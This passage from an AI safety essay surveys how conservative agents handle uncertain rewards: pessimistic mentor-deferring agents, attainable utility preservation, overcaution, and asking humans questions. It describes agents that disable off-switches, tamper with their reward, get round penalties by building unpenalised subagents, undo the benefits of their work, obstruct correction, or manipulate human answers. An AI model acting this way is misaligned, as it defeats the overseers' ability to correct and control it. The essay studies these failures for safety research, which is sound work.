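Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proposed repeatedly changing the proxy as a remedy. At each stage, the proxy covers the features with the largest and smallest effects on true value relative to the resources they use, while the agent holds the others constant. Under their assumptions, this reaches the best state. But as Neth points out, designers would need to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and they use proxies because they usually can't. Neth adds that even a set of proxies can miss features that nobody can measure.

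Neth suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether true value is rising or falling, but the harm may appear late or have a cause other than the proxy.

Designers could also add a candidate that penalises any large change to the world, so they would not have to know in advance what matters. But in a room where every useful action changes something, this candidate would be hard to distinguish from D.

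## When caution stops the agent from acting

A single extreme candidate reward can make a worst-case agent do nothing, as candidate D did to the clutter robot. Refusing to act is the most obvious form of overcaution, which means losing value by avoiding actions that are good under the true reward. An overcautious agent can also do its job and then undo the benefits, leaving the world as if it had never acted. Or it can act usefully but waste most of its opportunities because it never stops hedging between candidates.

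### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that can hand control to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, instead of freezing. The agent's hypotheses are world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow any sequence of actions, so each one includes a candidate reward.

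At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It keeps the most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets its pessimism.
2. It values each plan by its lowest expected reward under the models it kept. The value of the best plan by this measure is Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates the value X of letting that mentor act in that world.
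4. It defers to the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, where Z is a positive random number, or if Y is 0. Otherwise it follows its own best plan.

Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, so suppose we rescale the clutter robot's scores, mapping −20 to 0 and 10 to 1. The robot knows that its mentor would clear only the familiar items, and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| β | Candidates kept | Robot's own choice | Y | Chance of deferring |
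|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | Clear everything | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | A and B | Clear everything | 0.93 | 0 |
| 0.95 | A, B and C | Sweep only | 0.73 | 5.5% |

At the two lower settings, the robot expects to do better than its mentor and never defers. At β = 0.95 it plans to sweep, but under A and B the mentor would do better than sweeping, so the robot sometimes hands over control. If the robot also kept a candidate that gave every available plan a value of 0, Y would be 0 and the robot would always defer.

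### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter make a realisability assumption: the true environment is among the agent's world-models, and the mentor's policy is among its mentor-models. They also assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some fixed positive amount. Then, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of deferring approaches 0. Both results hold for any β below 1. Roughly, if the mentor could still do much better, the agent would defer often enough to learn how.

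Another theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take an event E, and let μ be the true environment. Let μ_E be a world-model that matches μ until E happens, then predicts a reward of 0 for ever. If the agent keeps μ_E, any plan that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or defers. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

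(1 − β)/w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E. If that prior is one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 to bring the bound down to 1%. A preliminary period in which the mentor takes every action can raise the probabilities of μ and μ_E together, which would allow a lower β.

The designers do not need to describe E or even be able to recognise it. But the agent's world-models must include μ_E, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every world-model within certain limits on computing time and memory. E must then be simple enough to detect within related limits. The theorem does not rule out the mentor causing E.

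Pessimism might also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose the agent is unsure whether its reward is the number an operator types or the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would expect little reward from doing so in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument.

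Running the agent is feasible only if its set of world-models is very simple. The performance results apply only in the long run, so they put no limit on how often the agent defers, or how much value it loses, before it catches up with the mentor. In general environments, no finite limit on total losses is possible, because a single mistake can have permanent consequences.

### What extra pessimism costs

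The theorem on unprecedented events applies to good events, such as the first cure for a disease, as well as bad ones. If the mentor never brings the cure about, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either.

More experience does not necessarily help. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative probabilities. If μ_E starts out a hundredth as probable as μ, it stays a hundredth as probable however long the agent runs without E happening. Only causing E and then receiving a reward can rule out μ_E. The agent can therefore become confident about familiar actions while it continues to avoid something harmless that nobody has tried.

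Cohen and Hutter still expect an agent with β = 0.99 to outperform a human mentor, because they think people often miss patterns that are at least 99% likely to be real. In their simplest example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1 point, and "tails", which earns half a point. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever β is. But they have no general theorem about how far the agent will surpass its mentor, or how quickly that advantage shrinks as β rises. They also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

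### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a different form of caution, attainable utility preservation (AUP). It is meant to let designers correct a mistaken reward before the agent does irreversible damage. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

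The designers supply a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random and need not include the true reward. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best long-run score the agent could get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s),

where R is its main reward, λ sets its caution, and Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch gains ability compared with being shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

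Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. They also tested relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises the agent for becoming less able to reach other states.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
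|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalising only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

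Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that an agent able to pursue one goal is often able to pursue others. The AUP agent in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without a model and compared actions only one step ahead failed the off-switch test.

When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the learning agent did not finish its task. Reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, which reduced every attainable score to 0. The penalty then equaled the scale it was divided by, so the total was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. The researchers suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does useful work.

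*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die on a large grid. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, but its reward did not account for damage to green ones. AUP used one auxiliary reward, derived from what the agent saw during random exploration. The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, run without a penalty.

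| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove cells | Similar | About 75% |

Caution did not always reduce the reward. In these runs, λ rose to 0.1 during training. With a maximum of 0.5 the agent became more conservative, and with still higher values it stopped moving. An agent given a simpler penalty on any change from the starting state usually earned nothing on the third task, where it wandered erratically. All these agents were tested on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew.

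### Undoing the benefits

In the vase test, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the world with what would have happened had the agent never acted, an intact vase counts as a side effect, so the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. AUP normally avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so putting it back would incur a penalty.

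Armstrong gives the example of an AI surgeon that operates so well that its patients have unusually little pain. If its designers tell it to keep the aftermath of surgery close to normal, it may hurt the patients to bring their pain back up to the usual level. Arbital's *Low impact* describes an AI that cures cancer and then takes steps to keep the annual death statistics constant.

Comparing each action with inaction could protect the patients after surgery, since doing nothing would leave their pain at 2. This comparison would not help if the designers had explicitly made normal pain levels the target. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) treats the baseline and the measure of change as separate choices. The paper identifies combinations that avoid three known bad incentives, but warns that there may be other bad incentives.

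Armstrong thinks a formula for staying near a baseline cannot be enough, because some changes are good. He proposed training an agent to learn from what usually happens around it. For example, people usually eat the sushi they order and rarely leave precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts. He expected the first such agents to be far too conservative, so the next step would be to make them less cautious without bringing back the harmful side effects.

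### Letting another machine do the work

Armstrong also found a way for an agent to satisfy AUP without being cautious. If the agent's only auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button d steps away, and it discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, its attainable score is proportional to γᵈ. The agent can then build a second machine that pursues the main goal with no penalty. Building it and doing nothing each take one step, so the attainable score afterwards is proportional to γᵈ⁺¹ in both cases and the penalty is zero.

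The second machine can then become extremely powerful. The penalty stays at zero as long as the machine doesn't make it easier or harder for the agent to reach the button. If the machine could carry the agent to the button, the agent could design it not to do so.

Turner responded by using the main goal itself as the auxiliary reward. If the agent becomes better able to achieve that goal, the quantity that the penalty measures necessarily changes. Armstrong was surprised by how well the restriction on losing power withstood his attempts to get around it, but he still expected AUP to fail for a superintelligent agent.

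*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents a more optimistic view of penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility. It predicts that, when resources are limited and the future is uncertain, agents under such penalties will build only subagents they can easily stop or redirect. This would make Armstrong's scenario less dangerous only if the original agent had a reason to stop the subagent.

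### Hedging for ever

An agent can avoid all these failures and still waste enormous resources. Armstrong expected his averaging AI to remain uncertain about human values, so Wei Dai objected that it would forever spend resources on values that people might have had but don't. People could limit the loss by shutting the AI down in time, but then their safety would depend mostly on their ability to shut it down.

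Wei Dai added that the AI might obstruct people's attempts to work out what they really value. If they succeeded, they would no longer share its uncertain goal and would want to change the AI or turn it off.

Armstrong replied that people might reasonably accept a known loss rather than maximise one candidate reward that was probably wrong. He believes human values have diminishing returns to resources, which would reduce the loss from hedging.

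Suppose an AI divides its resources equally among ten candidates, one of which is the true reward. People get 10% of the possible value if value is proportional to resources, or 32% if it rises with the square root of resources. An AI that put everything into its best guess would achieve full value with probability p and, at worst, nothing otherwise. Hedging is better on average if p is below 10% in the first case or 32% in the second. I think this makes Armstrong's position reasonable while the best guess is unlikely to be right, but Wei Dai's objection becomes stronger as people learn more about what they value.

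### When doing nothing is dangerous

AUP never penalises inaction, even when inaction leads to disaster. Suppose a car will crash unless it brakes immediately, and the score it can attain on the only auxiliary reward is 10 if it brakes and 0.1 if it does nothing. AUP divides the difference, 9.9, by the inaction score, 0.1, to get 99. With λ = 0.67, the car loses about 66 points for braking and none for crashing. It will brake only if the main reward for braking exceeds the main reward for crashing by more than those 66 points.

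A better default would be to pull over, but designers have to choose a suitable default for each situation. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, an essay about AI systems built somewhat like the human brain, discusses a related problem. It proposes giving every part of a plan a veto, and making "do nothing" automatically acceptable when the AI rejects everything else. One reader suggested a more active default, in which the AI would preserve its options, gather information and talk to the people involved. The author agreed that freezing for ever would eventually be a bad strategy, but was mainly concerned with AI systems that people could not yet trust to do more.

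Designers can also weaken the veto. Another reader was exploring a rule that lets an agent act only if no objective gives the action a negative score. This works well in the original clutter example if each candidate reward counts as an objective. Clearing everything is the only option with a negative score under any candidate, and clearing the familiar items has the best average of the remaining options. With candidate D included, the rule allows only inaction. The same reader considered an agent with a single utility function that avoids any possibility of a negative outcome. The reader suspected that this could paralyse the agent, since a negative outcome may always be remotely possible, and suggested making the agent averse to losses instead.

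A mentor is more flexible than a fixed default because a competent person can respond to the situation. But the mentor has to be available, and in the braking example they would have to respond almost instantly.

### Adjusting caution from experience

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the level of caution while the agent works. It extends AUP by replacing the auxiliary rewards with any set of overseers that can score actions, such as smaller AI models. An action's penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The agent maximises its own score minus λ times this penalty.

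Suppose the clutter robot's overseers are A, B and C, its baseline is doing nothing, and its own score is the average. The penalties are 38 for clearing everything, 11 for clearing only the familiar items and 6 for sweeping. The robot clears everything if λ is below about 0.05, clears only the familiar items if λ is between 0.05 and 0.46, and does nothing if λ is higher. The formula penalizes good and bad changes equally, so almost half of the penalty for clearing everything comes from improvements under A and B.

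Instead of fixing λ in advance, Overman and Bayati update it after every action:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α).

The loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss the designers will tolerate, and η sets how quickly λ changes. If α is 5%, one complete failure raises λ as much as 19 safe actions lower it. The long-run average loss is then at most 5%, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

The researchers tested this on modified software-repair tasks, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent with harmful aims. They also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games that tracks unethical behaviour, and found far fewer violations with little loss of reward. In both tests, the violation rate was close to the chosen target.

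This method addresses the problem of an agent that stays too cautious for too long, but its guarantee holds only if a high enough λ prevents further losses. Since a high λ makes the agent choose the baseline, the baseline itself has to be safe. The method also needs to observe failures, and it lowers λ after every safe action until a failure occurs. That may be acceptable for correctable coding mistakes, but not for a disaster that must never happen.

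## Asking a human which reward is meant

The clutter robot could be less cautious if somebody told it whether the unfamiliar objects were valuable. But questions take up people's time, so the robot shouldn't ask about every object. How useful an answer is depends on the robot's aggregation rule and its options.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a human can tell the robot which candidate is right, and asking lowers the robot's score by the same number of points whichever candidate that is. The robot then clears everything if the answer is A or B and sweeps if it is C, so it scores 10, 8 or 2. The table compares this plan with the best the robot can do without asking.

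| Rule | Without the answer | With the answer | Most the robot would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.4 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Largest regret | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Minimum | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The robot that plans for the worst case has no reason to give up any reward to ask. The worst answer it could get is that C is right, in which case it can score only 2, and it can already guarantee 2 by sweeping.

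In other situations a worst-case agent would sacrifice a lot of reward for an answer. Suppose there are two candidate rewards and three options, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 1) under the two candidates. Without an answer, the agent takes the third option and guarantees 1. With an answer it scores 10 under either candidate, so it would sacrifice up to 9 to ask. If it can toss a coin between the first two options, it guarantees an average of 5 without asking, so it would sacrifice only up to 5. Randomising doesn't help in the clutter room, because no option scores more than 2 under C.

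The amount of reward the worst-case robot would give up for an answer also depends on the zero point. If we add 20 to all of C's scores, the robot can guarantee 5 without an answer and 8 with one, so it would now give up at most 3. The amounts for the average and for minimax regret stay the same.

Sometimes a human can answer only a narrower question, such as whether the objects are clutter. The next table shows the value of each of three yes-or-no questions and how many bits of information it gives about the candidates. A fair coin toss gives one bit.

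| Question | Information | Worth to an averaging robot | Worth to a minimax-regret robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A right? | 0.97 bits | 1.1 | 1 |
| Is B right? | 0.88 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Is C right? | 0.47 bits | 2.2 | 4 |

Asking about C is the most valuable question, though it gives the robot the least information. It is as valuable as being told which candidate is right, because A and B both favour clearing everything. Asking about B gives the robot a good deal of information but never improves its choice. If the human answered the question about C wrongly 10% of the time, it would be worth about 1.5 points to the averaging robot instead of 2.2.

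### Questions that reveal the most about the reward

Some methods choose the questions whose answers are most informative. DivDis, a method by Lee and colleagues, trains classifiers, called heads, that disagree with each other, then uses a few labelled examples from the new setting to choose between them. Lee and colleagues prefer to have the model pick the most informative examples, because a random sample wastes labels on examples where the heads agree. Suppose one head recognises animals, another recognises backgrounds, and the two agree on 80% of the new photographs. Telling them apart would take five labels on average if the photographs were chosen at random, but only one if the model picked a photograph on which they disagree.

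Active inverse reward design asks a designer to compare whole reward functions. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is setting up a flight-booking assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a night flight. Her first reward counts only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight. She adds a penalty for layovers, and the assistant picks the $7 daytime nonstop flight she wants. She stops there, forgetting to penalise night flights, so the assistant later books one.

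The original inverse reward design would learn only that Alice likes the $7 flight best. The active version shows her two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would pick an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 night flight. She wouldn't book either flight, but she reveals that she dislikes night flights by choosing the first reward. Asking for the best of ten possible rewards has only ten possible answers, whereas comparing them in pairs can reveal any of about 3.6 million orderings.

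The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if her true reward were known. The subtraction rules out questions that she would answer more or less at random. In a second kind of question, most of the weights are fixed and Alice sets one or a few of the others, perhaps by moving a slider while she watches how the agent's behaviour changes.

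Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choices among 100 flights and on a grid with 20 hot and cold objects. After as few as five questions, even small, randomly chosen ones led to better behaviour in new environments than repeated use of the original method. Larger questions did better at first. Actively chosen questions clearly outperformed random ones, especially later, when a random question was unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remained.

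A simulated designer, not a human, answered all of these questions. It followed the same formula, with the same error rate, that the method used to interpret the answers. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, such as lava.

Liampas's risk-averse batch version is meant to fix this by having the agent ask questions after deployment. The agent groups the environments it encounters into batches, and the human answers the same question separately for each environment in a batch. The next table shows how many answers each version needed in his experiments.

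| Method | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| One training environment | About 50, and still not exact |
| Batches of 5, five questions per batch | 30 |
| Batches of 5, one question per batch | 15 |
| Batches of 10, three questions per batch | 10 |

Asking about more environments was more useful than asking more questions about the same one. Larian and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion. When Liampas introduced new features with every batch, the agent needed about 40 answers. Cautious planning is supposed to protect the agent until it has those answers, though it lowered reward in his other experiments.

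A batch still takes a lot of human effort, because one question about ten environments needs ten answers. Liampas tried asking for a single answer per batch, based on total performance, but the agent then never settled on a reward. The answers in his experiments also came from a program with access to the true reward, whereas a person would have to judge each reward by the behaviour it produces.

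### Questions that improve the decision

An agent can often find a good policy while most of the reward is still unknown. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) uses minimax regret to choose both the policy and the questions. The agent starts with a lower and an upper bound on the reward for every action in every state. It then asks a person whether one of these rewards is at least as high as the midpoint of its range, and either answer halves the range.

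The method uses two policies to decide which range to halve: the agent's current minimax-regret policy, and the policy an imaginary adversary would use to show how much better the agent could have done. Each range covers the reward for one action in one state, and it counts for more if either policy often takes that action in that state. Even a wide range gets no questions if neither policy ever does.

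The researchers tried this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, the method's policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the method proved that its policy was optimal after fewer than 100. At that point, the ranges still had 68% of their original total width. A simpler strategy of always halving the widest range left only 16%, but reduced regret more slowly.

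In another test, a system divided computing resources between two servers. It had 900 unknown rewards, and its largest regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions about only 12% of the rewards. When it used the worst-case rule to choose both its policy and its questions, it asked about 68% of the rewards and its policies were worse. On the random problems, the regret-based questions eventually led to better guaranteed scores than the worst-case rule's own questions did, so a worst-case agent's policy is a poor guide to what it should ask.

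In Regan and Boutilier's method, the agent can stop asking questions when its largest possible regret is too small to justify another. People find it hard to put numbers on rewards, so Regan and Boutilier suggest turning each question into a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Their method treats every answer as correct, so a single mistake could permanently rule out the true reward. They left unreliable answers to future work.

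In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) ask people what a robot may change. Their robot has to reach a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. The other routes require opening a door, and the faster of these also require moving a box that might contain something fragile. The robot treats everything it has not asked about as forbidden.

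The robot first works out which permissions could matter. Another box and another door are irrelevant because the best route would never disturb them, whatever the owner allowed. Permission to move a box is useless without permission to open the door behind it. The robot may ask one question about a limited number of things, and it picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better off it could have been with a different question of the same size.

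The researchers ran 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their method found an equally good question in every comparison with an exhaustive search, and took much less time. A greedy method that added carpets to the question step by step did nearly as well for small questions. The gap between the two methods was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

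In a variant, the owner might allow the robot to open a door if it closed the door afterwards. Using the greedy method, the robot asked two questions about the same door. Using the minimax-regret method, it asked about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step and the carpet matters more.

The robot in these tests always knew at least one safe route, so a badly chosen question could not make it less safe. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, considers a robot that starts without knowing one. The robot's goal is to find a safe route, or prove that none exists, using as few questions as possible on average.

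### When people can't give a good answer

All these methods assume that a person knows the answer and can express it. But the answer can depend on the wording of the question. Somebody might say yes to both "Do you want to keep these?" and "Can I get rid of these?" People may also have no settled view. Armstrong suspects they have none on how to extend a concept like "liberty". Even a clear answer can conflict with behaviour, as when Alice asks for avocado toast but eats cake.

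Another difficulty is explaining to people what they are being asked. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes likes the idea of detecting when concepts that used to match start to differ, but he is unsure what a very capable AI should do next. An image classifier can show a person some pictures. A more advanced AI might find a difference between two extremely complicated abstract concepts, and Byrnes doesn't know how to write code that would explain this to a human. If the AI wanted to learn what the person meant, it could use its own intelligence to work out how to ask. But then the question would depend on that desire and could not be an independent check on it.

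Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper on active inverse reward design, is more optimistic. He thinks an AI doesn't have to solve the problem of extending human values if it is motivated to ask people what they prefer and to explain the options and their consequences well. If the answer would depend on how the question is worded, the AI could ask people how they want it worded.

Armstrong replied that an AI with bad aims would look for loopholes in any requirement to ask humans. An AI that cared only about meeting the requirement would be dangerous too, because it could fill the universe with imitation humans who always gave it feedback. The AI therefore has to be well motivated first, and Armstrong thinks this takes much more knowledge of human values than Shah assumes. Even knowing when to ask is hard. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually pointless, but it is vital if a cat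 is trapped between the robot and the wall.

Shah answered that a person can help someone without knowing how their values would extend to every situation. He thought a human could even help an alien, making some mistakes but probably not causing a catastrophe. Armstrong disagreed, because the human would misread the alien's answers without a theory of how its mind works. Shah replied that the helper should learn that theory first and be very conservative until then. Armstrong suspected that the theory might be impossible to learn. Both agreed that an AI could be aligned without knowing all human values, as long as it knew enough to work out the rest when it needed to.

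Shah's view is convincing for questions like the clutter robot's, because the owner knows whether the objects are valuable and the robot can ask without having a theory of ethics. Armstrong's objection is stronger when the AI is powerful enough to influence the answer.

The risk of manipulation depends partly on how the AI uses the answer. If the averaging robot treats the answer as evidence about a reward that already exists, talking the owner into saying that A is right makes the answer uninformative, and the robot's expected score falls from 8.6 back to 6.4. But if the designers define the reward as whatever the owner says, the robot can expect a score of 10 by getting the owner to say A. Treating answers as evidence removes this incentive only if the robot correctly understands how its own behaviour affects them.

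### Learning when to ask

An agent can also ask a human what to do, rather than which reward is right. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies agents that face a possible catastrophe at every step. The score for each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. With a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, an agent has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps.

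Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent must either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, their algorithm can bring both the rate of questions and the gap between the agent's safety and the mentor's towards zero as the number of steps grows.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that also need to earn rewards. In the paper's example, one of an agent's two actions leads to permanent high reward ("Heaven") and the other to permanent low reward ("Hell"). The agent can't learn by trial and error because its first mistake is permanent. Under some earlier guarantees, an agent that enters Hell still counts as successful, since it then does as well as anyone could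 from there. The paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place.

The part of their algorithm that avoids catastrophe works as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for a similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action.
3. If the closest one is further away than a threshold, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
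4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

For example, if the clutter robot planned to throw out a strange instrument, it would look for something similar that its owner had thrown out. If it found nothing, it would ask a human.

The main assumption is that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The researchers give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the cancer risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that treats the two spots as similar may make a serious mistake. The agent needs only a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, but getting one is still difficult.

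The agent never receives a score for safety, so its behaviour can't depend on which measure of safety is right. The guarantee against catastrophe therefore holds for every measure that satisfies the assumption at once, and nobody has to list the candidates. However, the agent's performance only approaches the mentor's, so if the mentor would sweep dust over delicate instruments, the agent may learn to do it too.

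The guarantee may also take far too long to be useful. In the bound for avoiding catastrophe, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks roughly in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2)),

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If n is 1, T has to grow 10,000-fold to cut this share to a tenth. If n is 10, it has to grow by a factor of 10²². Real agents would need simpler situations or stronger assumptions to become self-sufficient in a reasonable time.

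Overman and Bayati's method does not need a measure of similarity, but it learns from failures, so asking a human in advance is better when the first failure would be irreversible.

### Acting, asking or waiting

An agent should act without asking when no likely answer would change its choice enough to matter. Suppose C has a small probability p, and A remains twice as probable as B. An answer about C then changes the averaging robot's choice only if C is right. That change gains 22 points, so asking gains an average of 22p points. If the robot loses 1 point by asking, it should clear the room without asking when p is below about 4.5%.

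The question is worth most, about 3.4 points, when p is about 15%. At that probability, clearing everything and clearing only the familiar items have the same average score. If C were almost certain, the answer would be unlikely to change the robot's decision to sweep, so asking would again be worth little. An answer that applies widely is worth more. With p at 10% and the same objects in 50 rooms, a single answer would be worth up to 110 points.

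These figures are only as accurate as the estimate of p. A minimax-regret robot, which ignores p, would give up as many as 4 points for an answer even if C had a probability of one in a million.

If nobody can answer yet, the agent can often do part of the task. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want an agent to start on a plan and pause only before a step that would make a candidate reward harder to pursue. AUP penalises a whole plan for its effects, which can stop the agent from starting. Their version applies the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action, and counts only losses:

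Impact(s, a) = average over rewards r of max(Qᵣ(s, ∅) − Qᵣ(s, a), 0).

The clutter robot could clear the familiar items while its owner was out, then stop when it reached the unfamiliar ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that questions should be relevant and timely, so a household robot shouldn't ask about the colour of the walls when it is supposed to be baking a cake.

Waiting for a human's answer makes sense when a mistake would be permanent and the answer is worth the delay. It is a bad choice for a car that has to brake immediately. It also achieves little if people have no settled answer and are not trying to reach one. The agent then has to act on some compromise between the candidate rewards, or leave the disputed part of the task alone.
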